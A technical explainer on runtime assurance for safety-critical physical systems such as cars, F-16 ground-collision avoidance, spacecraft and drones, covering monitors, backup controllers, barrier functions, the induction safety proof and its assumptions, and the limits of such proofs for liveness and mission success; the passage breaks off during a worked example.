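# What runtime assurance guarantees and what it leaves unprotected

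## The parts of a runtime assurance system and the claim it makes

Runtime assurance (RTA) is a method of keeping a physical system safe while a controller that nobody has fully verified is running it. Engineers add a monitor, which checks the unverified controller's commands during operation, and a simpler controller whose behaviour they have verified. The unverified controller runs the system most of the time. The monitor overrides any command that would take the system somewhere from which the simpler controller could no longer keep it safe.

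Runtime assurance is older than the current interest in machine learning. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), lists applications in road vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft, robot arms and walking exoskeletons, under names as different as active safety, sandboxing and emergency braking. Its main example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. Auto GCAS predicts whether the aircraft can still clear the terrain ahead, and just before it would be too late, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The unverified controller here is the pilot, while in much of the recent work it is a neural network.

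### Why a learned controller is hard to verify in advance

Engineers normally establish the safety of aircraft software before the aircraft flies. They work out what would happen if each component failed, and develop it more rigorously the worse the consequences would be. They write down what the component must do, trace every requirement to the code, and test the result. The standards body ASTM calls this design-time assurance in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which offers runtime assurance (RTA) as an alternative or an addition to it.

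A neural network fits this process badly. Its behaviour comes from training on data and is encoded in many numerical weights, so a reviewer cannot match a requirement to a line of code. The requirements are also hard to write. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network that estimates the position of a runway or taxiway centre line from camera images, so that an aircraft can steer by it. The requirement that the aircraft stay on the taxiway is clear, but nobody can turn it into a rule about which patterns of pixels should produce which estimate.

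Testing does not fill the gap. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022), a safety analysis of a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft, says that traditional verification might require far more testing than any programme could carry out. Researchers have mathematically proved properties of some neural network controllers, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that these systems are often too complex for a rigorous guarantee. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, add that a verified property or strong benchmark score for the network does not establish that the whole vehicle, with its sensors, planner and brakes, will behave correctly.

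RTA leaves the network unverified and limits its authority. Engineers instead verify the monitor and the simpler controller, which have an easier job because neither has to perform the task well. Emergency braking, for example, is fairly easy to analyse, even though it is a poor way to drive. However, engineers may be unable to define a monitor and a backup that are simpler to verify than the learned component, which Collins Aerospace lists as a potential problem. For the taxiing aircraft, the monitor needs its own trustworthy way to locate the taxiway, and the company's demonstration relied on several different monitors built from conventional algorithms.

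### One control cycle

Control engineers call the physical system under control the *plant*, whether it is a chemical works or a satellite. The *primary controller* is the high-performance controller that is not trusted to run on its own, and the *backup controller* is the simpler, verified one. The *monitor* determines whether the primary controller's command reaches the plant. These parts have many other names in the literature; ASTM, for example, calls the primary controller the complex function and the backup controller the recovery function.

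Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the arrangement with a car heading straight for a wall. Suppose that a neural network drives the car, that the backup controller does nothing except brake as hard as it can, and that the only written constraint is that the car must not hit the wall. At every update of the controls, the following happens:

1. Software combines the sensor readings into an estimate of the plant's state, here the car's position and speed. ASTM's architecture has an input manager at this point, which checks the readings for consistency before the monitor or the backup uses them.
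2. The primary controller produces a command, such as "keep accelerating".
3. The monitor takes a mathematical model of the car and predicts where the command would leave it a moment later. From that predicted state it makes another prediction, this time with the brakes fully on, and checks whether the car would stop short of the wall.
4. If the car would stop in time, the command goes through to the plant unchanged. If it would not, the RTA system alters the command or sends the backup controller's command instead.

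The long prediction in step three is about the brakes. The monitor needs to predict the neural network's behavior only for the next moment, so it can work without any information about how the network works. If the check fails, the backup takes over from the present state, which passed the same check one cycle earlier, and the formal proof builds on that fact.

*Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of this kind for a spacecraft that must keep pointing within a permitted angle. Because small unknown torques disturb a real spacecraft, the monitor computes a region containing every state the craft could reach, rather than a single predicted path as in the car example. The monitor passes a command only if the whole region stays within the permitted angle and ends up inside a smaller region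 where the researchers had already verified the backup controller. They tested the system on a laboratory platform while a person gave unsafe commands with a joystick.

A backup controller may never act. Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022) describe the backup as a certificate that continued safety is always within reach. If the backup action is braking, for example, the monitor must verify that braking would work, and the system doesn't have to brake as long as it would.

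Monitors can watch more than the plant's predicted path. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of preliminary recommendations from NASA, also covers monitoring the primary controller's inputs, outputs and internal computation. An implausible camera image or an output outside its normal range can then trigger the backup even if the aircraft is in no immediate danger.

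### The constraint set, the recoverable set and the envelope

The *constraint set* contains every state that breaks none of the written safety constraints. In the example, it contains every state in which the car has not hit the wall, including the state in which the car is an arm's length from the wall at motorway speed and no controller can prevent the crash.

The *recoverable set* is the part of the constraint set from which the backup controller can keep the plant inside the constraint set forever. For the car, it contains the combinations of distance and speed from which full braking can still stop the car before the wall. The set depends on the backup controller as well as the plant. A backup that could steer around the wall as well as brake would have a larger recoverable set, which would let the primary controller operate in more states.

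Authors use "safe" and "safe set" for both the constraint set and the recoverable set. Hobbs and colleagues reserve "safe set" for states from which a given controller will respect the constraints for all time, which corresponds to the recoverable set. Abate and colleagues, whose team shares several members with Hobbs's, call a state safe when it satisfies the pointing constraint at that moment, so every state in the constraint set counts as safe. ASTM defines a "safe state" as a condition within acceptable limits, which is also closer to the constraint set.

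A monitor has to act at the edge of the recoverable set or earlier, because one that waited for the edge of the constraint set would apply the brakes as the bumper touched the wall. The difference between the two sets also changes what a reported result means. "The vehicle stayed in the safe set" may mean only that it had not crashed so far, or it may make the much stronger claim that at every moment the backup could still have prevented a crash.

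The *envelope* is the written constraints together with the boundary that the monitor enforces. ASTM defines the two separately. Its "predefined bounds" are limits that the system must never break, and any violation counts as a failure of the RTA system. Its "trigger threshold" is a limit derived from those bounds, at which the monitor switches to the backup, and crossing it is an ordinary event. Because models and sensors are never exact, designers usually leave a buffer between the threshold and the point past which the backup can no longer prevent a violation. A large buffer, however, makes the backup interrupt the primary controller unnecessarily. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

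### Switching and filtering

An RTA system can override a command by switching controllers or by filtering the command. Switching came first, in the Simplex architecture, which *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) traces to the computer scientists Seto and Sha. Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", as Crenshaw (2008) summarises it, describes a system that switches between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while the system was running. Under Simplex, the plant receives either the primary controller's command or the backup's. A *safety filter* instead selects, from all the commands that would keep the plant recoverable, the one closest to the primary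 controller's request. Where Simplex would slam on the car's brakes, a filter would first reduce the acceleration and then brake harder as the wall came nearer. Filtering is smoother and avoids rapid switching between controllers near the boundary, which can wear out actuators. It generally takes more computation, because the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every update.

With switching, designers must also decide when to return control to the primary controller. Some systems return it as soon as the danger condition clears. Others keep the backup in control until a further condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, keeps pulling up until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish these recovery controllers, which handle an emergency and then return control, from reversionary controllers, which take over and complete the rest of the task more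 simply. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes variants in which the safe side of the system passes information to the complex side to reduce unnecessary takeovers.

### The guarantee

Hobbs and colleagues state the central claim strongly: a properly assured RTA mechanism keeps the whole system safe for all time, regardless of the primary controller. Elsewhere in the same tutorial they warn that the guarantee is invalid when the real system departs significantly from its model. With the conditions written into it, the claim is this:

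*If the plant starts in the recoverable set, if the model and the measurements are accurate to within the margins that the designers allowed for, and if the monitor and the backup controller work correctly and on time, then the plant never breaks the written constraints, whatever the primary controller does.*

None of the conditions concerns the quality of the primary controller, so the conclusion holds even if the network outputs noise. The main practical attraction of RTA is that a team can retrain or replace the network without repeating the safety verification, provided that the new network cannot interfere with the monitor or the backup. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, describe this benefit as decoupling mission completion from safety assurance.

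Hobbs and colleagues are more cautious about relying on this. They write that RTA should raise confidence in a system's safety but should not replace some confidence in the primary controller, which is relevant to the dispute over certification. They also advise against RTA where a simple controller would be enough or where engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively, because the extra parts cost money, can fail, and give an attacker more targets.

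The conditional sentence leaves three questions open.

The monitor assumes that its estimate of the plant's state and its model of how the plant moves are accurate, but either can be wrong. If the car's sensors place the wall further away than it is, the monitor can approve a fatal command even if it calculates correctly. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* examines whether a monitor for learned control of mobile-phone networks can still evaluate its switching condition when an adversary corrupts the measurements.

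The guarantee covers only the hazards that the written constraints address. A hazard is a condition in the world that can lead to harm, and it exists whether or not anyone wrote it into the envelope. The car in the example has one constraint, about a wall, so the guarantee does not cover hitting a cyclist or being hit by the lorry behind when the car brakes. The developers of Auto GCAS dealt with several cases of this sort by hand. For example, they required the system never to start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could itself cause harm. Engineers had to think of that case themselves, because the mathematics of avoiding the ground would not have produced the requirement.

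A system can satisfy its safety constraint without doing its job. A car that stops in front of a wall and stays there never violates the constraint, but it doesn't reach its destination either. Brat and Pai distinguish *safety-critical* RTA, which protects against harm, from *mission-critical* RTA, which is meant to assure that the whole system performs its function. They confine their recommendations to the safety-critical kind and accept a backup that delivers a reduced service. A mission-critical monitor has to watch different quantities. The one in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether the vehicle has completed its checkpoints, stayed out of restricted regions and kept enough of its mission budget to finish. A collision-avoidance monitor evaluates none of these.

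## What the safety proof establishes and what it assumes

The safety proof is a short induction. A designer shows that the plant starts in the recoverable set and that no single control cycle can take it out, so the plant stays there for as long as the system runs. Control engineers call a set *forward invariant* if a system that starts in it never leaves.

### The proof by induction

Divide time into steps, one for each control cycle. Let x be the plant's state at the start of a step and u the command that reaches the plant during that step. Let w be the disturbance, which stands for whatever the model cannot predict, such as a gust of wind or a patch of rough road. Nobody knows w in advance, but the designer assumes that it always lies within a known range W. The model F then gives the next state:

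next state = F(x, u, w), with w somewhere in W

Let R be the recoverable set. The proof uses three facts:

1. The plant starts in R.
2. R lies inside the constraint set, and if the backup controller acts from any state in R, the next state is also in R, for every w in W.
3. The monitor passes a command u from the primary controller only if F(x, u, w) is in R for every w in W. Otherwise it sends the backup controller's command.

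Suppose the plant is in R at some step. If the monitor passes the primary controller's command, the next state is in R by fact 3. If the monitor blocks the command, the backup controller acts, and the next state is in R by fact 2. Since the plant starts in R, it follows by induction that it is in R at every later step. R lies inside the constraint set, so the plant never breaks a constraint.

In this argument, the primary controller only supplies u, and the monitor tests every u in the same way, so the guarantee does not depend on the quality of the network.

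*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) proves this result for a plant with a finite number of states and no disturbance, so each command leads to exactly one next state. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) gives the test for a linear model with disturbances. A learned command passes only if the actuators can execute it and every possible next state is in the safe set.

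Wabersich and Zeilinger also relax fact 2. Their backup may take the plant out of the set, as long as it never breaks a constraint. Before their software approves a command, it computes a complete sequence of backup commands that would take the plant from the next state to a region known to be safe. If the software finds no new sequence in the next cycle, it follows the old one. The induction then shows that a safe plan exists at every step, rather than that the state belongs to a particular set. Hobbs and colleagues point out that nobody then has to verify the program that proposes the backup manoeuvres, even if it is a neural network, because the monitor checks each proposal before relying on it.

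The recoverable set depends on what the backup can do forever, but a computer can simulate only a limited time ahead. Designers solve this by finding a small set of states that they can separately prove to be invariant. For example, a parked car stays parked, an aeroplane can circle at a fixed height, and a spacecraft can follow a closed orbit without using its engines. If the simulated backup manoeuvre reaches such a set without breaking a constraint, a prediction of a few seconds is enough, because the plant can remain there indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues add that the computer checks the predicted path only at separate points, which does not strictly prove that the path stays within the constraints between them. Designers can account for this by using slightly tighter constraints at those points.

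### Why the monitor must look at the backup's future

Miller and colleagues show with a small example that a simpler monitor can fail. This monitor, which they call a natural and popular design, predicts where the primary controller is taking the plant and steps in if it predicts a constraint violation.

The example plant has three states: start, middle and unsafe. In the start state, the backup controller keeps the plant where it is, while the primary controller moves it to the middle state. From the middle state, both controllers lead to the unsafe state. A monitor that checks one step ahead passes the primary controller's first command because the middle state breaks no constraint. One step later, it detects the danger and switches to the backup, which can no longer keep the plant out of the unsafe state.

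Extending the monitor's horizon does not solve the problem in general. Miller and colleagues note that one can always lengthen the path between the point of no return and the unsafe state, so that the violation lies just beyond the horizon. For example, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A monitor with a one-second horizon that assumes constant speed first predicts a collision with a wall when the wall is 20 metres away, which is too late. A two-second horizon would be long enough at this speed, but at 40 metres per second the car needs 100 metres to stop and the horizon covers only 80.

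The monitor in the induction proof avoids this failure because it checks whether the backup could still keep the plant safe after the next step. It also does not need to predict what the network will do several seconds ahead.

This safer rule can block a primary controller that would never cause harm, as Miller and colleagues show by changing one arrow in their example. From the middle state, the primary controller now returns the plant to the start state, while the backup still takes it to the unsafe state. Left alone, the primary controller would move the plant back and forth between the two harmless states forever. However, the only recoverable set is the start state by itself, because the backup cannot handle the middle state. The monitor therefore keeps the system safe by rejecting every command from the primary controller, starting with the first.

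A car has the same problem if its network can steer around an obstacle but its backup can only brake. The monitor will stop the car in front of an obstacle that the network would have steered around. The monitor is working correctly, because showing that the command was harmless would require evidence that the network will steer at the right moment, and RTA is supposed to make such evidence unnecessary. A designer can recover some of the lost freedom by building a more capable backup, but then has more to verify.

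Miller and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning, a method that trains a program by rewarding good outcomes, to decide when to switch. The program earns a reward for each step in which the primary controller acts and receives a penalty in every unsafe state. They prove that a large enough penalty makes safety and performance compatible. Such a penalty outweighs all the reward a program could collect elsewhere, so any policy that reaches an unsafe state has a negative total. If the best possible policy has a total of zero or more, it must be safe.

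The theorem is correct, but unlike the induction proof, it applies to the best possible policy, which training generally only approximates. Miller and colleagues tested the trained programs in simulation and chose the best performer among those that had stayed safe. Their optimal policy also depends on how the primary controller behaves, since it may enter the middle state only because this particular controller will come back. A team that replaced the controller would have to establish safety again.

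### The barrier condition

A safety filter adjusts the command by degrees instead of accepting or rejecting it, so its proof uses a function that measures how much room is left. Call this function h. It is positive inside the recoverable set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. For a car moving towards a wall at speed v, at distance d, with maximum braking b, a suitable choice is:

h = 2bd − v²

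The car needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, so h is zero or more exactly when full braking would still stop it in time.

For the car to stay in the set, h must not fall once it has reached zero. A result known as Nagumo's theorem makes this precise: under some technical conditions, a set is forward invariant if and only if dh/dt ≥ 0 at every point where h = 0. A filter cannot easily use the theorem in this form, because the condition applies only on the boundary itself and allows anything a millimetre inside it. Filters therefore enforce a condition that applies everywhere in the set:

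dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. The simplest choice is α(h) = kh for some positive number k. The condition then lets h decrease at a rate of at most kh. This limit shrinks with h, so h can approach zero but cannot cross it. Engineers call a function h that makes this possible a *control barrier function*.

The condition for the car follows from a line of calculus. Let a be the commanded acceleration, with braking as a negative number. The distance d falls at rate v, and the speed v changes at rate a, so dh/dt = −2v(b + a). Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for a gives:

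a ≤ −b + k(2bd − v²)/2v

At a speed of 20 m/s, with maximum braking of 8 m/s² and k = 1 per second, the filter lets the network accelerate at up to 2 m/s² when it is 50 metres from the wall. At 30 metres, the filter requires braking of at least 6 m/s², and at 25 metres it requires the full 8 m/s². The designer can choose how early the filter acts by changing k. With k = 0.5, it would require braking of at least 3 m/s² at 50 metres. Hobbs and colleagues saw this early action when they simulated switching and filtering on the same simple plant, where the filters kept slightly further from the boundary than the switching designs did.

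The filter only works if a permitted command exists at every point in the set. For the car, one does, because full braking makes dh/dt exactly zero. If the designer had instead used h = d, the distance to the wall, dh/dt would be −v, which does not include the acceleration, so no command could change it at that moment. The function h therefore has to depend on speed as well as position. Hobbs and colleagues consider the main difficulty of the method to be finding a large set where every point has a permitted command.

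The proof relies on the existence of a permitted command instead of a backup controller, so this kind of filter can run without a backup. Hobbs and colleagues still recommend one for cases where the filter finds no solution. The proof also treats time as continuous, while a real filter updates its command at intervals and holds it in between, so a rigorous implementation needs some margin for how far h can change between updates.

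Disturbances make the condition stricter. In *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances* (Abate and Coogan, 2020), the filter may send a command only if the barrier inequality holds for every disturbance in the assumed range. The disturbance enters the inequality linearly, so if the range is a box, the filter only has to check the corners.

The disturbance range changes the recoverable set as well as the test. Suppose the car's real acceleration can differ from the commanded one by up to 3 m/s². On the old boundary, a car that commands 8 m/s² of braking may brake at only 5, so h falls below zero and no command can prevent it. The designer has to start again with h = 2 × 5 × d − v². At 20 m/s, this moves the boundary from 25 metres to 40.

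Abate and Coogan prove that their filter always keeps the plant out of the unsafe states, for any disturbance within the range. The theorem places a mild condition on the primary controller, which must be Lipschitz continuous, so its command cannot jump as the state changes. Many neural networks satisfy this condition, but one that chooses between "left" and "right" does not. The step-by-step induction proof does not require this condition.

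### Where each assumption enters

If every premise of the proof is true, the plant cannot break a constraint. Any violation in a real system therefore means at least one of the following premises was false.

1. **The plant starts in the recoverable set.** The induction has no first step without this. If an operator turns on the monitor when the car is already too close to the wall, the proof does not apply. The same can happen during a journey, because a lorry that pulls out creates a new obstacle and therefore a new, smaller recoverable set. The car may be outside it even though the monitor has worked perfectly up to then. Hobbs and colleagues advise designers to choose a backup that draws the plant back into the set after an unexpected push. This is sensible engineering, but it helps only if the plant has not yet passed the point where a violation is inevitable.

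2. **The recoverable set is invariant under the backup controller.** The proof relies on this whenever the monitor blocks a command. Proving it becomes hard as the number of variables grows, and the methods that work on complex plants often produce a set much smaller than the largest possible one. Part of the evidence may also be numerical. Llanes, Abate and Coogan, in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, built a filter that keeps two small drones apart. They derived the shape of their initial safe region from a linear approximation of the drones' motion, and then determined its size numerically. The theorem about the filter can be no more certain than that calculation.

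3. **The model and the disturbance range contain the real dynamics.** The proof uses this at every step, whichever controller is acting. Hobbs and colleagues remark that real systems rarely if ever follow their models exactly, so everything depends on the range. A wide range makes the recoverable set small and the interventions frequent, which gives designers a reason to choose a narrow one.

4. **The error in the estimated state has a known limit.** The monitor never sees x itself, only an estimate. Wabersich and Zeilinger assume that the state is fully observable, and the simple version of the proof does the same. To extend it, the monitor must treat the estimate as a region of possible states and pass a command only if it is acceptable from all of them. Small errors can matter. If a car travels at 21 m/s and the sensor reports 20, the stopping distance at 8 m/s² is 27.6 metres instead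 of 25.

5. **Decisions arrive in time.** The "next state" in the proof is the state after one cycle, and the monitor has to finish its calculation and deliver the result within that cycle. If it is late, the plant keeps following the old command, which nobody has checked for the extra time.

6. **The monitor, the backup controller and the actuators work.** Facts 2 and 3 describe what these components do, so a software error or a broken brake makes them false. The primary controller and the backup usually act through the same actuators. A worn brake therefore weakens the backup just when the monitor calls on it, and a second controller does nothing to prevent this.

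The drone experiment shows how demanding the third premise can be. Llanes and colleagues included a disturbance to cover the differences between their simplified model and the real aircraft, and limited its sideways acceleration to ±5 × 10⁻⁷ m/s². For a 700-gram drone, a sideways force of less than half a millionth of a newton would exceed that limit, and the air moved by the two drones' propellers almost certainly pushed harder than that. The researchers also assumed that the drones reach any commanded thrust and rotation rate instantly, because the low-level controllers respond much faster than the rest of the aircraft. In the flight test, the drones kept a safe distance from each other although the primary controller was sending both to the same point. This is good evidence that the filter tolerates some error in its model, but it does not confirm the theorem, because the flight very probably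 fell outside the theorem's conditions.

Better algorithms have made the fifth premise much easier to meet. When Abate and Coogan simulated three vehicles under their filter, each optimisation took 0.54 seconds on average, while the simulated clock advanced by 0.01 seconds per step. The simulation could pause until each result was ready, which a moving vehicle could not do. Llanes and colleagues reduced the computation by concentrating the prediction on nine well-chosen moments within a one-second horizon. Their on-board computer most often needed between 2.5 and 3 milliseconds, in a control loop that allowed 10. A strict proof would still need an upper limit on the computing time, which measurements from one flight cannot establish.

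Engineers can check the components in the sixth premise one at a time. Hobbs and colleagues describe a method in which each component has a written contract stating that if its inputs meet certain assumptions, its output has certain properties. For example, the proof for the backup controller might assume a position error of less than two metres, which the navigation team then has to guarantee. Engineers can also use the contracts to find where a proof fails even though no component is defective. If the navigation team guarantees only an error of less than three metres, the system as a whole has no guarantee, even though both teams did their work correctly.

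Some systems check their own assumptions during operation. Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-avoidance system, monitors the equipment that supplies its data, and its requirements forbid an automatic recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed navigation unit, after which the system must not roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The check prevents a dangerous intervention but does not restore the guarantee, so the pilot has no automatic protection against hitting the ground until the fault clears.

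### A braking calculation

The example of the car and the wall shows how much a wrong number can matter. The car approaches at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its brakes can slow it at 8 m/s², and they take effect 0.2 seconds after the monitor triggers them. We assume for now that the car's speed stays constant during this delay.

The car covers 0.2 × 20 = 4 metres before the brakes act. It then needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The total is 29 metres, so a monitor that switches to the backup exactly 29 metres from the wall stops the car at the wall.

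Now suppose the road is wet and the tyres can provide only 5 m/s². The monitor still switches at 29 metres, and the car still covers 4 metres during the delay, leaving 25 metres for braking. The square of its speed at the wall is 20² − 2 × 5 × 25 = 150, so it hits the wall at about 12 m/s, or 44 kilometres per hour. Every component worked as designed, and the only false assumption was the braking figure in the model. If the designer had allowed for braking as weak as 5 m/s², the monitor would have switched at 4 + 40 = 44 metres and the car would have stopped.

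The assumption of constant speed during the delay is also a weak point, and is easier to miss. The primary controller is still driving during those 0.2 seconds, so the designer is assuming something about the behaviour of the one component that the proof was meant to leave unrestricted.

Suppose instead that the network accelerates at 3 m/s² until the brakes act. The car covers 4.06 metres during the delay and reaches 20.6 m/s. On a dry road it then needs 20.6²/(2 × 8), or about 26.5 metres, to stop, which raises the total from 29 metres to about 30.6. A car that switches at 29 metres therefore hits the wall at about 5 m/s. It is still moving that fast with a shortfall of only about 1.6 metres because braking removes a large part of the speed in the last metre or two.

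To repair the proof, the designer has to assume the worst command that the primary controller could give during the delay. The limit of 3 m/s² must come from something other than the network's past behaviour, such as the engine's power or a verified limit on the throttle. The guarantee then holds for any network. But the size of the recoverable set depends on how much the network's commands can affect the car before the backup takes over, so a more powerful car needs a larger distance even if its network always drives gently.

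If the designer allows for the wet road and for acceleration during the delay, the switching distance becomes about 46.5 metres. On a dry road, this monitor would step in about 16 metres earlier than necessary. A monitor that measured tyre grip would avoid most of these early interventions, but its proof would then depend on the accuracy of that measurement.

### The assumption that the proof never uses

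Calling the result "safe" also requires assuming that the constraints describe the hazards. The induction does not use this assumption and would work equally well for constraints unrelated to danger.

Hobbs and colleagues define safety for critical systems as freedom from conditions that could lead to an unacceptable loss, including death, injury, pollution and mission failure. Their mathematics covers much less. In one of their examples, a wingman aircraft must stay at least 30 metres from its leader. The wingman would satisfy this constraint even if it crashed into a hillside 100 metres behind the leader.

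In an example from Abate and Coogan's paper, three vehicles travel in a line, and the filter has to keep the distance between neighbours below 8 units. To keep the example simple, Abate and Coogan ignore collisions and let the distances become negative, so one vehicle may pass through another. This simplification is reasonable for demonstrating an algorithm and doesn't affect their proof, but it means that a controller can be safe by their definition and still let vehicles collide.

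Designers can add constraints, but each one may shrink the recoverable set and change what counts as a backup. Hobbs and colleagues describe a spacecraft that must keep its distance from another and never run out of fuel. A backup that held its position by firing the thrusters would keep that distance for a while but eventually run out of fuel. Backups that can coast indefinitely are therefore better, such as an orbit around the other craft that needs no thrust. The proof can show that such an orbit satisfies both constraints. Whether these two constraints are enough depends on the spacecraft and its surroundings, and engineers have to judge that through hazard analysis, testing and experience.

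## Why the proof does not extend to progress or mission success

Suppose the designer of the self-driving car adds a requirement that it must eventually reach its destination, and the car then stops in front of the wall permanently. The monitor checks one control cycle at a time, and the waiting car does not break the new requirement in any cycle, because it could still set off in the next one. The induction only rules out a violation at each step, so it cannot establish that the car arrives.

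Computer scientists faced the same difficulty with programs. Reis and Aguiar's *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024) traces the notion of safety to work on program correctness in 1977. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider formally defined the matching notion of liveness in 1985.

### Safety and liveness properties

Alpern and Schneider describe a running system by its *execution*, the infinite sequence of states it passes through. If the system stops, its last state repeats forever. A *property* is the set of executions that meet some requirement. A *finite prefix* is the beginning of an execution up to some moment, and is all a monitor can have observed by then.

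- A property is a *safety property* if every execution that violates it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy it.
- A property is a *liveness property* if every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies it.

"The car never hits the wall" is a safety property, because a record that ends in a crash is enough to show a violation. "The car eventually arrives" is a liveness property. A car that has stood still for a year may still arrive, so no record of its past can show a violation. Adding a one-hour deadline makes this a safety property, because once an hour passes without arrival, nothing later can repair the violation.

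Many requirements are neither safety properties nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that any such requirement splits into one of each. Let P be the requirement. Let the safety property S contain every execution whose finite prefixes can each be continued into an execution in P. Let the liveness property L contain every execution in P and every execution outside S. Then P is the overlap of S and L.

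S is a safety property because any execution outside S has a prefix with no continuation in P, and therefore no continuation of that prefix is in S. L is a liveness property because every finite prefix has a continuation in L. If some continuation of the prefix is in P, that continuation is also in L. If none is, every continuation is outside S and therefore in L.

For the requirement "the car arrives without ever hitting the wall", S is "the car never hits the wall", and L is "the car eventually arrives, or at some moment hits the wall". L can allow a crash because S already rules crashes out. The induction proof establishes S and has no bearing on L.

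The theorem covers requirements that can be judged from a single execution. A requirement that at least 95 per cent of missions succeed is not covered, because one flight cannot show whether it holds. Much of what an operator means by mission success is statistical in this way, and experiments provide better evidence for it than proofs do.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that watch each step a program is about to take and can intervene only by halting the program. Schneider showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

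Suppose a monitor lets every acceptable execution run and halts every unacceptable one. It must halt an unacceptable execution after some finite prefix, based only on that prefix. It would therefore halt every other execution with the same prefix, so those must all be unacceptable too. A requirement that meets this condition is called a safety property. The requirement that a program eventually release a file is not one, because a program that has not yet released the file may still do so. The monitor may wait forever for the release, but if it halts the program, it may cut off an execution that would have complied.

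The converse does not hold, because a monitor cannot enforce every safety property by halting the program. A deadline is the simplest exception, because time keeps passing after the program halts.

*Edit Automata* (2005), by Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker, describes more powerful monitors, which can also suppress actions and insert ones that the program never requested. The resulting sequence of actions must always satisfy the policy, and a program that already complies must keep its behaviour.

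A shop might require a customer program to eventually pay for everything it takes. An edit automaton can enforce this policy by suppressing each "take" until it observes the matching "pay", then inserting both together. If the program never pays, the take never happens. The policy has a liveness part, because the program could always pay for an item later, so a monitor that can only halt programs could not enforce it.

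This method requires the monitor to store the suppressed actions, perhaps without limit, and the program to carry on as though they had happened. It also works only if a delayed action does as well as a prompt one. If the program never pays, the policy holds because nothing happens, but the shopping doesn't get done.

Edit automata can also be hard to design. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) note in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* that it is unclear how hard it is to generate one from a given specification, and that a specification does not determine a unique automaton. A policy defines which executions are acceptable, but not which acceptable execution should replace a bad one.

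### From programs to vehicles

A runtime assurance system already edits commands by suppressing the primary controller's command and inserting another. However, it cannot use the shop's method, because a monitor cannot hold back a minute of driving until the journey has turned out well and then release it all at once. It also cannot insert "arrive" as a command, because arriving takes many correct commands in a row, and some controller has to work them out.

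Halting a vehicle is also harder than halting a program, because a car at speed keeps moving. A vehicle monitor therefore has to act at the edge of the recoverable set and can't wait for the forbidden step itself, as a program monitor can.

Abate and colleagues combine the two ideas. They write requirements in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about the order of events, and translate each requirement into a small machine. The machine reads the events so far and classifies them as certain to satisfy the requirement, certain to violate it, or undecided. Each combined state pairs the plant's state with the machine's state, and there is a region of these pairs from which the backup controller can avoid a violation forever. The induction proof then works on the pairs, so it covers rules such as "never dock before the inspection is complete", which depend on the past as well as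 the present position.

The paper restricts the method to safety properties. According to the paper, enforcing a liveness property on a physical system "appears to be essentially equivalent to solving the controller synthesis problem", which means building a controller that does the whole job. The paper offers this as an informal remark, without proof.

Suppose a team wants to guarantee arrival whatever the primary controller does. The monitor may have to switch to the backup at any moment, and the backup must then reach the destination. The team must therefore build and verify a backup that can complete the mission from every state in which the primary controller is allowed to act. The team also needs a rule for when the primary controller must hand over to the backup. Without one, the primary controller could drive in circles forever while the monitor correctly confirms, in every cycle,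 that the backup could still reach the destination. With both in place, the team can guarantee arrival, but the guarantee comes from the verified backup.

Abate and colleagues tested their system on a one-tenth-scale model racing car, with a person driving by remote control as the primary controller. The requirement, taken from the film *Back to the Future*, was that the car had to be going faster than 2 m/s when it passed a clock tower 2.54 metres from the start. The backup could only brake to a stop before the tower. In the reported trial, the driver first proposed commands that would get the car past the tower fast enough, then switched to commands that might not. The system rejected the change and carried out the driver's earlier plan, and the car passed at sufficient speed. The backup alone would have stopped the car short of the tower, so the progress came from the primary controller.

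The paper classes its formula for this requirement as a safety property, but the formula also includes a liveness requirement. It states that the car is not past the tower *until* it is past the tower and fast, and in standard temporal logic "until" requires the second event to happen eventually. A car that stops permanently in front of the tower therefore violates the formula as written, although no finite prefix of its run is enough to detect the violation. The system enforces a weaker requirement, which also allows the car never to pass the tower.

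Miller and colleagues found another difficulty when they treated the choice between controllers as an optimisation problem. Their example has a start state, a goal state and a reward state. From the start, the backup controller moves the plant to the goal, and the primary controller moves it to the reward state. Either controller then returns it to the start. Each visit to the reward state earns one point, and later points count for less. The hard requirement is that the plant must visit the goal at least once.

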